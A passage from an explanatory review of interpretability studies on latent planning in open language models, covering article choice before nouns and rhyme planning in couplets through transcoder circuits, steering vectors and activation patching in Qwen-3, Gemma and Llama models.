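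As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the same position. Setting these to 0 sometimes hurt performance, but multiplying them by 5 didn't improve it. This rules out the idea that strongly amplifying any active features would produce "an". The control is fairly weak, though, because most random features have little to do with the next word. A stronger control would have used features that influence the article as much as the planning features do but have no connection to the noun.

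### Whether the noun works through other features

The decoder direction of an "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Combined with a general tendency to write some article after "is", this simpler mechanism would be enough to produce the right one, without further features that turn the planned noun into a choice of article.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features again with all other features frozen. Removing the planning features now did much less harm, and multiplying them by 5 hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must have passed through later features, probably the ones that promote "a" or "an".

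They also steered the models with such features while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which again suggests that the noun features don't promote the article directly. In the stories, these features also caused the noun itself. The interventions on the original prompts provided little evidence about that effect because they measured only the article.

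One could still object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit that happens to take several tokens, so writing "an" would involve no more planning than writing the first half of a long word. Hanna and Ameisen respond with the dog example. "Is 1 dog left" is a much less plausible unit, yet removing or amplifying the features for "1" affected the choice of "is" in the same way. The objection may therefore hold for some of the nouns, but not for the whole pattern.

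The ability is uneven across languages. In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, and none got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Over ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another, and the measure word changed to match in up to 52% of cases. When they froze the other features, the effect was about half as large. The direct route therefore seems to matter more in Chinese, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

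### Smaller models from other families

Small models may anticipate the noun too, although the title *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* could suggest that they don't do so at all. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) found signs of this when they studied the choice between "a" and "an" in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B, without using transcoders.

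They trained a linear map to estimate the model's state one token ahead, where it predicts the noun, from its state just before the article. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the actual noun up to about 90% of the time, far more often than randomly chosen words. They also found a direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. When they used the map to carry this direction back to the position before the article and changed the model's state along it, the article switched between "a" and "an" in roughly 84–90% of cases at the best layer.

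However, the steering result has a simpler explanation. Late in the network, the state before the article already reflects the decision to write "an", and the map may have learned to use that decision as a clue that the word after the article starts with a vowel sound. Changing the state along the carried-back direction would then reverse the choice of article directly, without involving an expected noun. This explanation accounts less well for the map's success at predicting the actual noun, since thousands of nouns can follow "an".

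Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's top predictions matched both the article and the noun in the text. Their results therefore don't contradict the recall figures for Qwen-3. Small models may well anticipate the noun when the context makes it obvious, but still write "a" by default when they have to work out the noun from a description.

### How the models find a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen first tested a prose task that falls between anticipating the next noun and planning a line of verse. The model had to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, including Qwen-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the model's whole state at that position with the state from a prompt that had led to another animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually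 kept the original one.

A rhyming couplet is a fairer test because the first line restricts how the second can end. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write first lines on 43 topics and kept 985 of the lines. Using new lines reduced the risk that the models would reproduce couplets from their training data. Each model then wrote a second line for each couplet, and Hanna and Ameisen used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the last words rhymed.

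The 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page". Smaller models did worse. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing".

For up to 100 successful couplets per model, Hanna and Ameisen drew a graph backwards from the rhyming word. One of their examples from the 14B model is "Fury burns where calm once stayed", followed by "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the circuit works roughly like this:

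1. On "stayed", the last word of the first line, features for its sound and features for the end of a line of verse are active.
2. The model writes the beginning of the second line with little sign of a planned ending.
3. A few words before the end, "near end of line" features become active.
4. These make certain attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where the "end of line" features attract them.
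5. The heads bring the sound of "stayed" forward, and matching sound features stay active in the second line until the model writes "laid".

Qwen-3 therefore retrieves the rhyme late. In Claude's graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the second line begins. In Qwen-3, the end of the first line mostly encodes a sound, which the model retrieves when it produces the rhyming word. The example fits this account, since "laid" rhymes but is the wrong verb (shadows lie, or lay), the sort of error one would expect if the model had not planned the ending.

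Because the graphs freeze attention, Hanna and Ameisen tested steps 3 to 5 on the models themselves:

- Multiplying the "near end of line" features by 5 early in the second line made models above 0.6B rhyme more than two tokens sooner. Some wrote several rhymes in a row, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- Multiplying the same features by −5 reduced the share of lines that rhymed to below 20% in these models, although all the lines had rhymed before.
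- Multiplying the "end of line" features on the first line by −5 had about the same effect, and the new lines still read fluently.
- Hanna and Ameisen also took the five heads whose attention to the first line depended most on the "near end of line" features, and redirected that attention elsewhere. Rhyming fell again, but by 20 to 30 percentage points less.

The last of these is the most convincing because it changes so little. Multiplying a whole group of features by −5 could interfere with rhyming in many ways, while redirecting five heads interferes mainly with the lookup. Rhyming often survived the redirection, which suggests that other heads also carry the sound. Patching experiments without transcoders, reported in *Where's the Plan?*, support the same location. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme far more often than replacing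 it at the newline.

The lack of word features at the end of the first line could be due to a limitation of the transcoders. The a/an task makes this less likely, because features for a planned noun did appear in the same transcoders on that task, so they can represent planned words, at least when the word comes soon after.

### Replacing one rhyme with another

Hanna and Ameisen next asked whether the sound features at the end of the first line control the rhyme. They had to find these features automatically, which was difficult because Qwen-3 represents a sound like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. They selected features that respond most to short pieces of text, provided that at least seven of the top ten pieces start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. They judged that most of the selected features were right, but that this rule missed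 a good number.

The researchers multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet with a different rhyme, at 7 times their original strength. The model then wrote a new second line. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of these lines ended in a perfect rhyme with the new sound, and up to 60% at least matched its vowel.

This is good evidence for forward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. Something at the end of the first line determines a sound that the model writes many tokens later, and few lines would rhyme with an arbitrary new sound by chance. But the plan is limited. The features respond to word pieces containing the sound, so they may represent little more than how the last word is pronounced.

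Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the models' ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. This comparison slightly favors the steering, because they only steered couplets that the model had already rhymed. They also found the factors −3 and 7 by trying values by hand, so other settings would probably do worse. However, the rule misses some rhyme features, which must have left part of the old sound in place, and a more complete set might well have raised the 40%.

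### Whether the steered line prepares for its rhyme

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than a line produced by random sampling without steering. In the two smallest models, steering made no more difference than random sampling.

But a changed line does not necessarily lead more naturally to the new rhyme, as the odd run of words starting with "de" in Claude's steered lines showed. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested whether the new wording licenses the new rhyme, meaning that it makes a word with that sound easier to reach. For example, one first line ends in "light", and the 14B model continued with "A heart once whole now fractured, lost in endless, silent night". Suppose we want the second line to rhyme with "day" instead.

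1. Steer the model towards the new sound and let it write the line again. Say it writes "A heart once whole now longs to see another day" (this line is made up).
2. Remove the last word from both lines. One now stops at "endless, silent" and the other at "another".
3. Give the model each unfinished line in turn, with the steering still on, and let it finish.
4. Over many couplets, count how often each kind of line gets an ending with the new sound.

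If the model had prepared for "day", it should produce the new rhyme more often when the line stops at "another" than when it stops at "endless, silent". "Another day" is an obvious phrase, while after "endless, silent" the model would have to use a less fitting word such as "grey".

Hanna and Ameisen found that the models reached the new rhyme about as often from the original line as from the steered one. The late-retrieval circuit explains this well. If the model retrieves the sound near the end of the line, and steering has changed what it retrieves there, it will retrieve the new sound whichever line it is completing.

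Hanna and Ameisen also ran the test without steering and counted how often the model ended the line with the *old* rhyme. It did so nearly 100% of the time when given the original lines, but only about 60% of the time when given the steered lines. This gap is little evidence that the model had prepared for the rhymes in the original lines, because the first figure was bound to be close to 100%. They had selected couplets in which the original line rhymed, and a model that always takes its most likely next word will write the same last word again when given its own line back.

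So the test neither shows strong backward planning nor rules it out. I think one reason to be careful with the negative result is that Hanna and Ameisen counted only whether the ending rhymed, not whether it made sense. "Endless, silent grey" counts for as much as "another day", so a steered line could lead up to its ending much better and still get the same score.

The other reason is that they injected a sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues injected a particular word, "green". Dozens of words may share a sound, and almost any line can end in one of them, so the model has little to prepare for until it has chosen a word. The result is therefore evidence against Qwen-3 preparing its lines for a sound, but it is a weaker test of whether a model would prepare for a particular word such as "rabbit". The 8B and 14B models did show slight differences in the direction that backward planning predicts.

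### Features for a particular word

In a small minority of couplets, the circuit contained a feature for a particular word before the model wrote it. These "say X" features often appeared when the word came at the end of a short phrase. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the model uses these features to plan a phrase, but not a whole line.

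To test this, they amplified "say X" features outside poetry. They had the models continue the beginnings of 100 sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, while multiplying the features by 3, 5 or 7. One original continuation was "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature amplified, it became "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature led to phrases like "had a recurring dream".

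A program then checked whether each continuation contained the word, and Claude judged whether the text was coherent up to that point. Claude agreed with human judgement 80% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen took a sample of the continuations that passed both checks and assessed by hand whether the model had adapted the preceding words to suit the word.

Larger models produced the word and adapted the preceding words more often, but even for the 14B model, only about 10% of continuations met all three conditions. The result depended heavily on the steering strength. If the steering was too strong, the model wrote the word where it made no sense, or wrote nothing else.

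"In the night" is at least a clear case of the relevant kind, because "in" and "the" lead up to the planned word. It isn't clear how the feature produces these words. It could activate other features that work out a suitable phrase, or it could simply promote "in" and "the" along with "night", because the three often occur together. Rerunning the experiment with the other features frozen, as in the a/an task, would help distinguish these possibilities. Hanna and Ameisen lean towards the idea that models promote common phrases ending in the planned word, but describe their uncertainty as high.

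### How much this says about Claude

All the circuits come from one family of models, which Hanna and Ameisen chose partly because good transcoders for comparable models weren't available. Late retrieval in Qwen-3 could therefore be due to the models' size or to how Alibaba trained them, and the experiments don't separate the two. The Qwen-3 result is compatible with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses candidate words at the newline, but it shows that a model can write a good rhyming couplet without doing so. Claude's ability to rhyme is therefore not in itself a reason to believe that it plans.

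Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training may explain why planning is rare. In pretraining, a model always sees the real text so far. If it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text still has "an", and the model continues from there. It never has to continue from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs would require this, and might therefore put more pressure on the model to plan. Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this idea, but comparing couplets from the same model before and after such training would test it fairly directly.

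## Steering rhymes in 23 open models without a transcoder

In *What's the plan?* (January 2026), Jim Maar, Denis Paperno, Callum McDougall and Neel Nanda tested 23 open models using simple steering vectors instead of transcoder features. The models come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and have 1 to 32 billion parameters. Nearly all are included in both a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. The computing cost $600 to $800, according to the project's page on Manifund, a site where researchers ask for small grants.

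Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models from 1 billion parameters upward. But Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that even the 14B Qwen-3 model prepares a line for its rhyme. Both groups tested the 8B and 14B Qwen-3 models, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how they looked for planning.

### How the steering works

A rhyme family is a set of words that rhyme with each other, such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten families, or 1,050 in total. The researchers used 85 lines from each family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They steered between 20 ordered pairs of families, for example from "-ee" to "-ight". The vector for a pair is

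s = m × (average of x over "-ight" lines − average of x over "-ee" lines)

where x is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and m is 1.5. Averaging over many lines removes most of what is peculiar to any one of them, such as its topic.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the residual stream has two dimensions and averages (2, 1) for "-ee" lines and (1, 3) for "-ight" lines. The difference is (−1, 2), so with m = 1.5, s is (−1.5, 3). Adding s to a new "-ee" line's state of (2.2, 0.8) gives (0.7, 3.8), slightly past the "-ight" average. With m = 1, the vector would move the average "-ee" state exactly onto the average "-ight" state. Maar and colleagues found that somewhat larger values worked more consistently, perhaps because they make up for errors in the estimate.

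They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line. For each model and pair, they kept the layer and position with the largest effect. They sampled 50 completions for each of the 20 test prompts, which gives 1,000 couplets per condition.

Steering on the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are also the weakest at rhyming. For the most capable models, a few example lines were enough to compute a working steering vector, and sometimes a single pair was enough.

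### The regeneration metric

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether such words really lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues used a regeneration metric:

1. Take a couplet that the model has written. Say the first line ends in "brick" and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
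2. Delete the first line, so that nothing in the text calls for a rhyme with "brick".
3. Delete the last word of the second line, which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every".
4. Let the model fill in the missing word, and check whether it rhymes with "brick".

A model that wrote the line without regard for the rhyme should return to that rhyme only by chance. The researchers estimated the chance rate from how often the new words fell into the other rhyme families, and all 23 models returned to the rhyme more often than that. When the researchers repeated the procedure on steered lines and counted words with the new rhyme instead, the rates were close to those for unsteered lines.

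The models may beat chance on unsteered lines partly because of topic. A first line ending in "night" is often about darkness, so the second is likely to mention stars or lamps and end in "light" or "bright", whether or not the model is planning a rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because their first lines still suit the original rhyme, while the count is of second lines that end in a different one. The steering vector could carry some meaning as well as sound, since "night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning, but this is less plausible for a family like "-oat".

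A high score also doesn't show how far ahead the model prepared. One steered line ends in "sun and rain". "Rain" is easy to predict after "sun and", so the model may have selected the phrase only three words before the end. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 prepared over similarly short phrases.

To see how early the rhyme matters, Maar and colleagues gave the steered and unsteered models the same second line and compared their predictions at each token. They counted the tokens where the top prediction differed and those where the two probability distributions were far apart. Larger and instruction-tuned models had more of these differences, but the position of the first one depended much less on model size. On prompts that the models rhymed reliably, an earlier first difference didn't necessarily go with better rhyming. Sometimes the rhyming word came before the line reached a natural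 end.

### A changed plan or a changed cue

The last word of the first line also determines which rhyme the model needs. Adding an "-ain" vector at "brick" may simply make the model treat "brick" as if it rhymed with "pain". A model that has no plan and looks back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme would then produce the new rhyme too. Successful steering at this position therefore shows that the model uses the sound of that word, as any rhyming model must.

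Maar and colleagues rule out an even simpler explanation, that all the words in a family end in the same token and the vector just swaps one token for another. Most of the rhyming words are single tokens, and the results barely changed when the researchers kept only test lines whose last word is a single token in every model. The vector therefore seems to carry something about rhyme and not just spelling, though that could still be the sound of the cue.

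The paper's main argument for planning is that steering changes the intermediate words. If it replaced only the final word, the regeneration rate for the new rhyme would be near chance. This is decent evidence that the rhyme influences the line before its end. However, a model that prepares its lines would also prepare for the new rhyme if the first line were edited to end in "stain" instead of "brick". It could do so by looking back at "stain" before each new word, without storing a plan before the line began.

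The changed words are thus evidence for backward planning, in the loose sense that the coming rhyme affects the words before it, but they don't show that the model has a plan at the end of the first line. A useful test would compare steered lines with lines the model writes after such an edit. If both had the same endings and regeneration rates, the vector would probably be acting as a new cue.

### Steering at the newline

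The newline isn't a rhyming word, so steering there largely avoids this problem. The newline also corresponds to the position where Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" features. But newline steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions.

*Where's the Plan?* includes an independent rerun of this experiment, also with ten rhyme families and a multiplier of 1.5. In Gemma 3 27B, newline steering produced the target rhyme 85–95% of the time at the best layers. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had no detectable effect, although last-word steering worked. Size alone can't explain this pattern, because newline steering works in a 9B model but not in the 70B one.

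Maar and colleagues also looked at individual features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but are trained to reconstruct the model's internal state. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme. It is not active on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows no special activity on newlines. This is what one would expect if Gemma 2 9B carries the rhyme forward to the newline and Llama doesn't, but the evidence covers only one rhyme sound.

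For one prompt ending in "weep", the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B at the newline along the difference between this feature and one for "-eep". The target rhyme appeared in 832 of 1,000 lines, such as "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night".

Even in these two models, steering towards a particular word worked much less well. Maar and colleagues tried to make the second line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, keeping the rhyme the same. They changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Only a handful of prompts were suggestive enough to use for the vectors, which may explain some of the weakness. Still, Claude's reported plan included particular words, while the open-model results are mostly about sounds. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

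### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

To find out how the newline affects the second line, Maar and colleagues examined four couplets in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and looked for points around the middle of the second line where the steering strongly changed the next word. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, mattered a great deal.

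The researchers then ran the model without steering, but replaced these two heads' outputs with the ones recorded under steering. The scores below are the logit of the steered continuation's first token minus that of the unsteered continuation's first token, so a positive score means the steered token is the more likely of the two.

| Unsteered continuation | Steered continuation | Score without steering | Two heads replaced | Full steering | Effect recovered |
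|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick | sun and rain | −2.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 89% |
| in vain | quite sick | −3.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 93% |
| day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 66% |

Two heads out of hundreds thus account for most of the effect, and they were enough to reverse the model's preference in three of the four couplets. Four hand-analysed couplets are too few for a reliable average, and the percentages apply only to newline steering in this one model, not to last-word steering in the others.

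The heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain points, usually near the end. This is similar to the late retrieval Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, except that Gemma can retrieve the rhyme from the newline as well as the word. Later MLP layers then turn the retrieved information into predictions of specific words.

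Gemma 3 27B also uses both the last word and the newline. *Where's the Plan?* traces the newline's rhyme information in this model to five heads. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to either position alone, the model still rhymed and prepared its lines well. It failed only when they blocked both. Regeneration rates were highest with neither blocked, so the newline seems to contribute something, though the model can rhyme without it.

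### Choosing an article before the answer

Maar and colleagues applied the same steering to short questions. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and computed vectors from 13 questions about each. They then steered at one token near the end of a new question and let the model answer.

In all 23 models, steering towards "whale" or another noun that starts with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common. Steering towards nouns that start with a vowel did the opposite. The target noun also became more frequent, but it stayed well below its usual rate on questions that strongly suggested the other noun.

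Since the answer doesn't appear in the question, this is a somewhat better test than altering a rhyme cue. But questions about whales share more than their answer. The vector may make the model treat a question about a land animal as one about a sea animal, or it may directly raise the probability of "a". Hanna and Ameisen could separate such direct effects by freezing other features, which isn't possible with a single averaged vector.

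A small follow-up on Gemma 3 27B deals with part of this problem. The prompt said that there were seven keys and four were lost, and ended with "Now there". Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the vector must have done more than change the verb.

This case was unusually good. Across all the test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number to 1 only 9% of the time. Steering in the other direction changed "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3, which looks more like a direct effect on the verb than a new planned answer.

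### Why the regeneration metric and the licensing test can disagree

Hanna and Ameisen's licensing test compares how easily a steered model reaches a new rhyme from its original line and from its steered line. They found almost no difference, but Maar and colleagues' regeneration metric seems to show that lines do lead up to their rhymes.

The discrepancy probably arises mainly because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and the steering on while the model filled in the last word. Late retrieval can then supply the rhyme after almost any line, so any help from the preceding words is hard to detect. The regeneration metric removes the first line, so only those words can bring the rhyme back.

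A hypothetical example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose that, with no rhyme to match, the model ends "endless, silent" with an "-ay" word 2% of the time and "another" with one 20% of the time. Suppose also that steering works in 40% of cases and, when it does, always produces an "-ay" word, regardless of the line. With steering, the first line would then end in an "-ay" word about 41% of the time and the second 52%. The second rate was ten times the first without steering but is now only about a quarter higher, a difference that would be easy to miss in a noisy experiment.

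The tests differ in other ways too. Hanna and Ameisen steered with features selected by a rule that missed many of the relevant ones, so their intervention may have changed the lines less than an averaged vector does. They used only couplets the model had already rhymed and took the single most likely continuation, while Maar and colleagues sampled many continuations of every test line.

Both results can therefore be correct, because the words of a line may make its rhyme somewhat more likely even though the model could have rhymed without that help. Whether this counts as backward planning depends on how much preparation the term requires. Running both tests on the same steered lines from Qwen3 14B would show whether the disagreement comes from the measure or the steering.

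### Comparing planning across models

Jacopin repeated part of the rhyme experiment on three small models. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering reduced the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30%. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with a multiplier of 1 raised the share by 20 percentage points. He steered at a fixed layer, about 80% of the way through each network, although he describes this as an exact replication of the protocol. Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and found that last-word steering typically worked in lower layers. Making a model lose a rhyme is also much weaker evidence than making it produce a chosen one.

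Jacopin's more general objection is that the same multiplier disturbs different models by very different amounts, because their difference vectors differ in length. Before being multiplied by 1.5, the vectors had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B.

This is only partly convincing. Internal states can be much larger in one model than in another, but a difference of averages is on the model's own scale, so a multiplier of 1 covers exactly the distance between the two averages in every model. A fairer comparison would measure that distance against how much the states vary within one rhyme family. Scale also can't explain why steering helped rhyming in Gemma and hurt it in Llama, since Jacopin found the same reversal after matching the size of the disturbance.

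In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) had earlier reported that averaged steering vectors failed on rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. The target rhyme appeared less than 0.5% of the time for each of 20 rhyme groups, although the same procedure could change "Paris" to "Berlin". He first concluded that observing planning requires cross-layer transcoders. In July 2026 he limited this claim to the six other methods he had tried, citing Maar and colleagues' results.

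The scale objection matters most for rankings based on steering. The unsteered regeneration rates use no vector, and they are also generally higher in larger and instruction-tuned models. That fits Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that later training encourages planning, but the tuned models also rhyme better, and all the planning measures rise with rhyming ability. These measures are unlikely to detect planning in a model that seldom finds a rhyme.

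The evidence for a universal mechanism is therefore three findings that hold in every model tested: last-word steering changes the rhyme, regeneration beats chance, and steering a question changes the article. Together they make it likely that, even in 1B models, an expected word influences the words just before it. They don't show that these models choose an ending before starting the line, as Lindsey and colleagues claim Claude does. Steering at the newline comes closer to testing that claim, but its effect is far from universal.

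## Activation patching and the position that carries the rhyme

Activation patching replaces the state at one position with a state that the same model produced on another prompt. It doesn't need the many example lines or the hand-chosen multiplier that steering with an averaged vector usually takes. Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford University used patching to search for a planning site in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They presented the results, in *Where's the Plan?*, at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

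Ma and Rui call the state at a position a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word much better from that state than from the states at other positions. They call the position a causally active planning site only if replacing its state with one from a line that calls for a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

### What a probe can read at the newline

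Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets for the probes. Ma and Rui cut off the second lines, let each model write its own, and recorded the model's internal states. For each layer and position, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the model's line, and tested it on the other 200. They scored both exact matches and guesses that only rhymed.

As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on 1,200 passages of ordinary text. Its accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead it did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far better than the control probe predicted words at that distance.

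In the largest model of each family, these probes also clearly beat probes on the first word of the second line. The gap was 11 percentage points in Gemma 3 1B and 38 in Gemma 3 27B. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models up to 8B, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Ordinary text is a fairly weak control because most prose contains no cue to the word eight tokens ahead, whereas a couplet has its rhyming cue just before the newline. Suppose a model's newline state recorded only that the last word was "fright". From 1,000 couplets, a probe could learn that lines following "fright" tend to end in "night" or "light", and then predict the ending fairly well even if the model had not planned it. A better control would use unrhymed text in which a line happens to end in "fright". If a probe could recover the sound just as easily at that newline, the state would probably encode the last word rather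 than a prediction about the next line.

Ma and Rui raise a similar concern, that the newline may attend to the rhyme word and accumulate information about it that the model never uses. They test this with patching.

### Swapping the state at one position

The patching experiments used five pairs of prompts. The two first lines in each pair are the same except for the last word, and the two last words are close in meaning but don't rhyme: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. For one pair, the experiment goes like this:

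1. Run the model on the line ending in "dread" and save its state at the newline, at one layer.
2. Run it on the line ending in "doom", and put the saved state in the same place.
3. Let it finish the second line 20 times, and count how many of the endings rhyme with "dread".

Ma and Rui repeated this at each layer, both at the newline and at the last word of the first line. With five pairs, each figure is based on 100 lines. After one successful patch at the last word, a model that had been given "doom" wrote "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed".

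Using near-synonyms strengthens the design because the swapped states differ little in topic. A shift from "doom" to "bed" is therefore unlikely to come from the poem's subject, which was a possible explanation for some of the "rabbit" lines in Claude.

They also replaced a position's state at all layers at once. The table gives the percentage of lines that then ended in the new rhyme.

| Family and sizes | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
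|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76 | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 37, 78, 90, 85 | 1, 0, 0, 67 |
| Llama 3 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 59, 87, 79, 75 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |

Gemma 3 27B is the only model in which the newline controls the rhyme. The 7% figures for three Qwen3 models probably mean little, since some lines will end on the other rhyme by chance. One of the three, the 0.6B model, rarely rhymes.

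A model that can't rhyme won't produce the new rhyme no matter where the plan is, so zeros from newline patching are informative only in models where last-word patching works. In nine models besides Gemma 3 27B, last-word patching produced the new rhyme more than half the time, but newline patching did so at most 7% of the time.

The layer-by-layer results show how Gemma 3 27B differs. In its early layers, replacing the last word's state changes the rhyme, but replacing the newline's state does not. Around layer 30 of 62, this influence shifts from the last word to the newline, which Ma and Rui call a handoff. Presumably the model has copied the rhyme information to the newline by then, so changing the last word's state no longer affects the rhyme. At layer 33, patching the newline redirects 63% of lines (95% interval 48 to 78%).

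Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B show no handoff. Patching the last word remains effective in their later layers, while patching the newline has almost no effect at any layer. The second line therefore seems to take its rhyme directly from the last word, as Hanna and Ameisen found for smaller Qwen-3 models.

Ma and Rui ran two controls to check that the new rhyme comes from the inserted word and not from general disruption. They replaced the state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence, and each change produced the new rhyme at most occasionally. They ran these controls only at the last word, and only in Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, so neither control directly tests the newline result. This gap is not serious, because disruption would hardly make Gemma choose one particular rhyme two-thirds of the time, and replacing the state at the comma between the last word and the newline did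 almost nothing.

### The five heads that copy the rhyme

In Gemma 3 27B, attention heads must carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one attention head at a time, which had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attends to the last word. Three heads, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, put at least 95% of their attention on that word.

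Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads still did almost nothing. Replacing the outputs of the top five switched 46% of lines to the new rhyme, about three-quarters of the 63% switched by replacing the whole newline state at the best layer.

To isolate the route more strictly, they used path patching, which works in two stages:

1. Run the model on the "doom" line, but with the last word's state taken from the "dread" line. Save what the chosen heads then write at the newline.
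2. Run the model on the unaltered "doom" line, and replace only those heads' outputs at the newline with the saved ones.

The rest of the network receives "doom" throughout, so "dread" can affect the newline only through these heads, which carry information from the last word. With the same five heads, 57% of lines switched, about 90% of the 63%. Random sets of heads had no effect.

The 90% figure is less precise than it looks because it divides one uncertain rate by another, and the upper end of its interval is above 100%. Ma and Rui also tried different numbers of heads and reported the best result, though the neighbouring results were not much worse. The two prompts differ only in their last word, so simple patching and path patching ought to give similar results, and the difference between 46% and 57% may be mostly noise.

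It is also unclear whether all five heads matter. Patching the three with the strongest attention together does almost nothing, and the effect appears only when the next two are added. Those two might produce most of the effect on their own. Patching only that pair would settle this and show whether attention weight is a good way to find the heads that matter.

Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of the MLP layers at the newline, but this never produced the new rhyme, however many layers they included. If Gemma computed candidate endings there, as Claude's rhyme features are supposed to activate "rabbit" and "habit", the MLP layers would probably contribute. Attention heads that copy information from the last word suggest a simpler account, in which the newline holds a second copy of the cue. The newline would then encode the sound to rhyme with, but not a chosen word.

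Patching could test whether the newline state carries something more specific than the rhyme. The test would use two first lines that end in the same word but suggest different endings for the second line, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Both lines require the same rhyme, so if swapping their newline states switched the second line's last word, the newline would have to carry more than the rhyme. In the closest existing experiment, Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 3 27B between "night" and "light" at the newline, which had a moderate effect on one prompt.

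### Readable information that the model does not use

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, a probe can read the coming rhyme much better at the newline than at the next word, but replacing the model's state at the newline does not change the rhyme. These two models therefore probably do not plan at the newline, although the probes alone would suggest that the largest model in each of the three families does.

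Jacopin found a similar mismatch in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The model's state at a newline depends on the last word of the line before it, but swapping that state doesn't change the rhyme of the next line.

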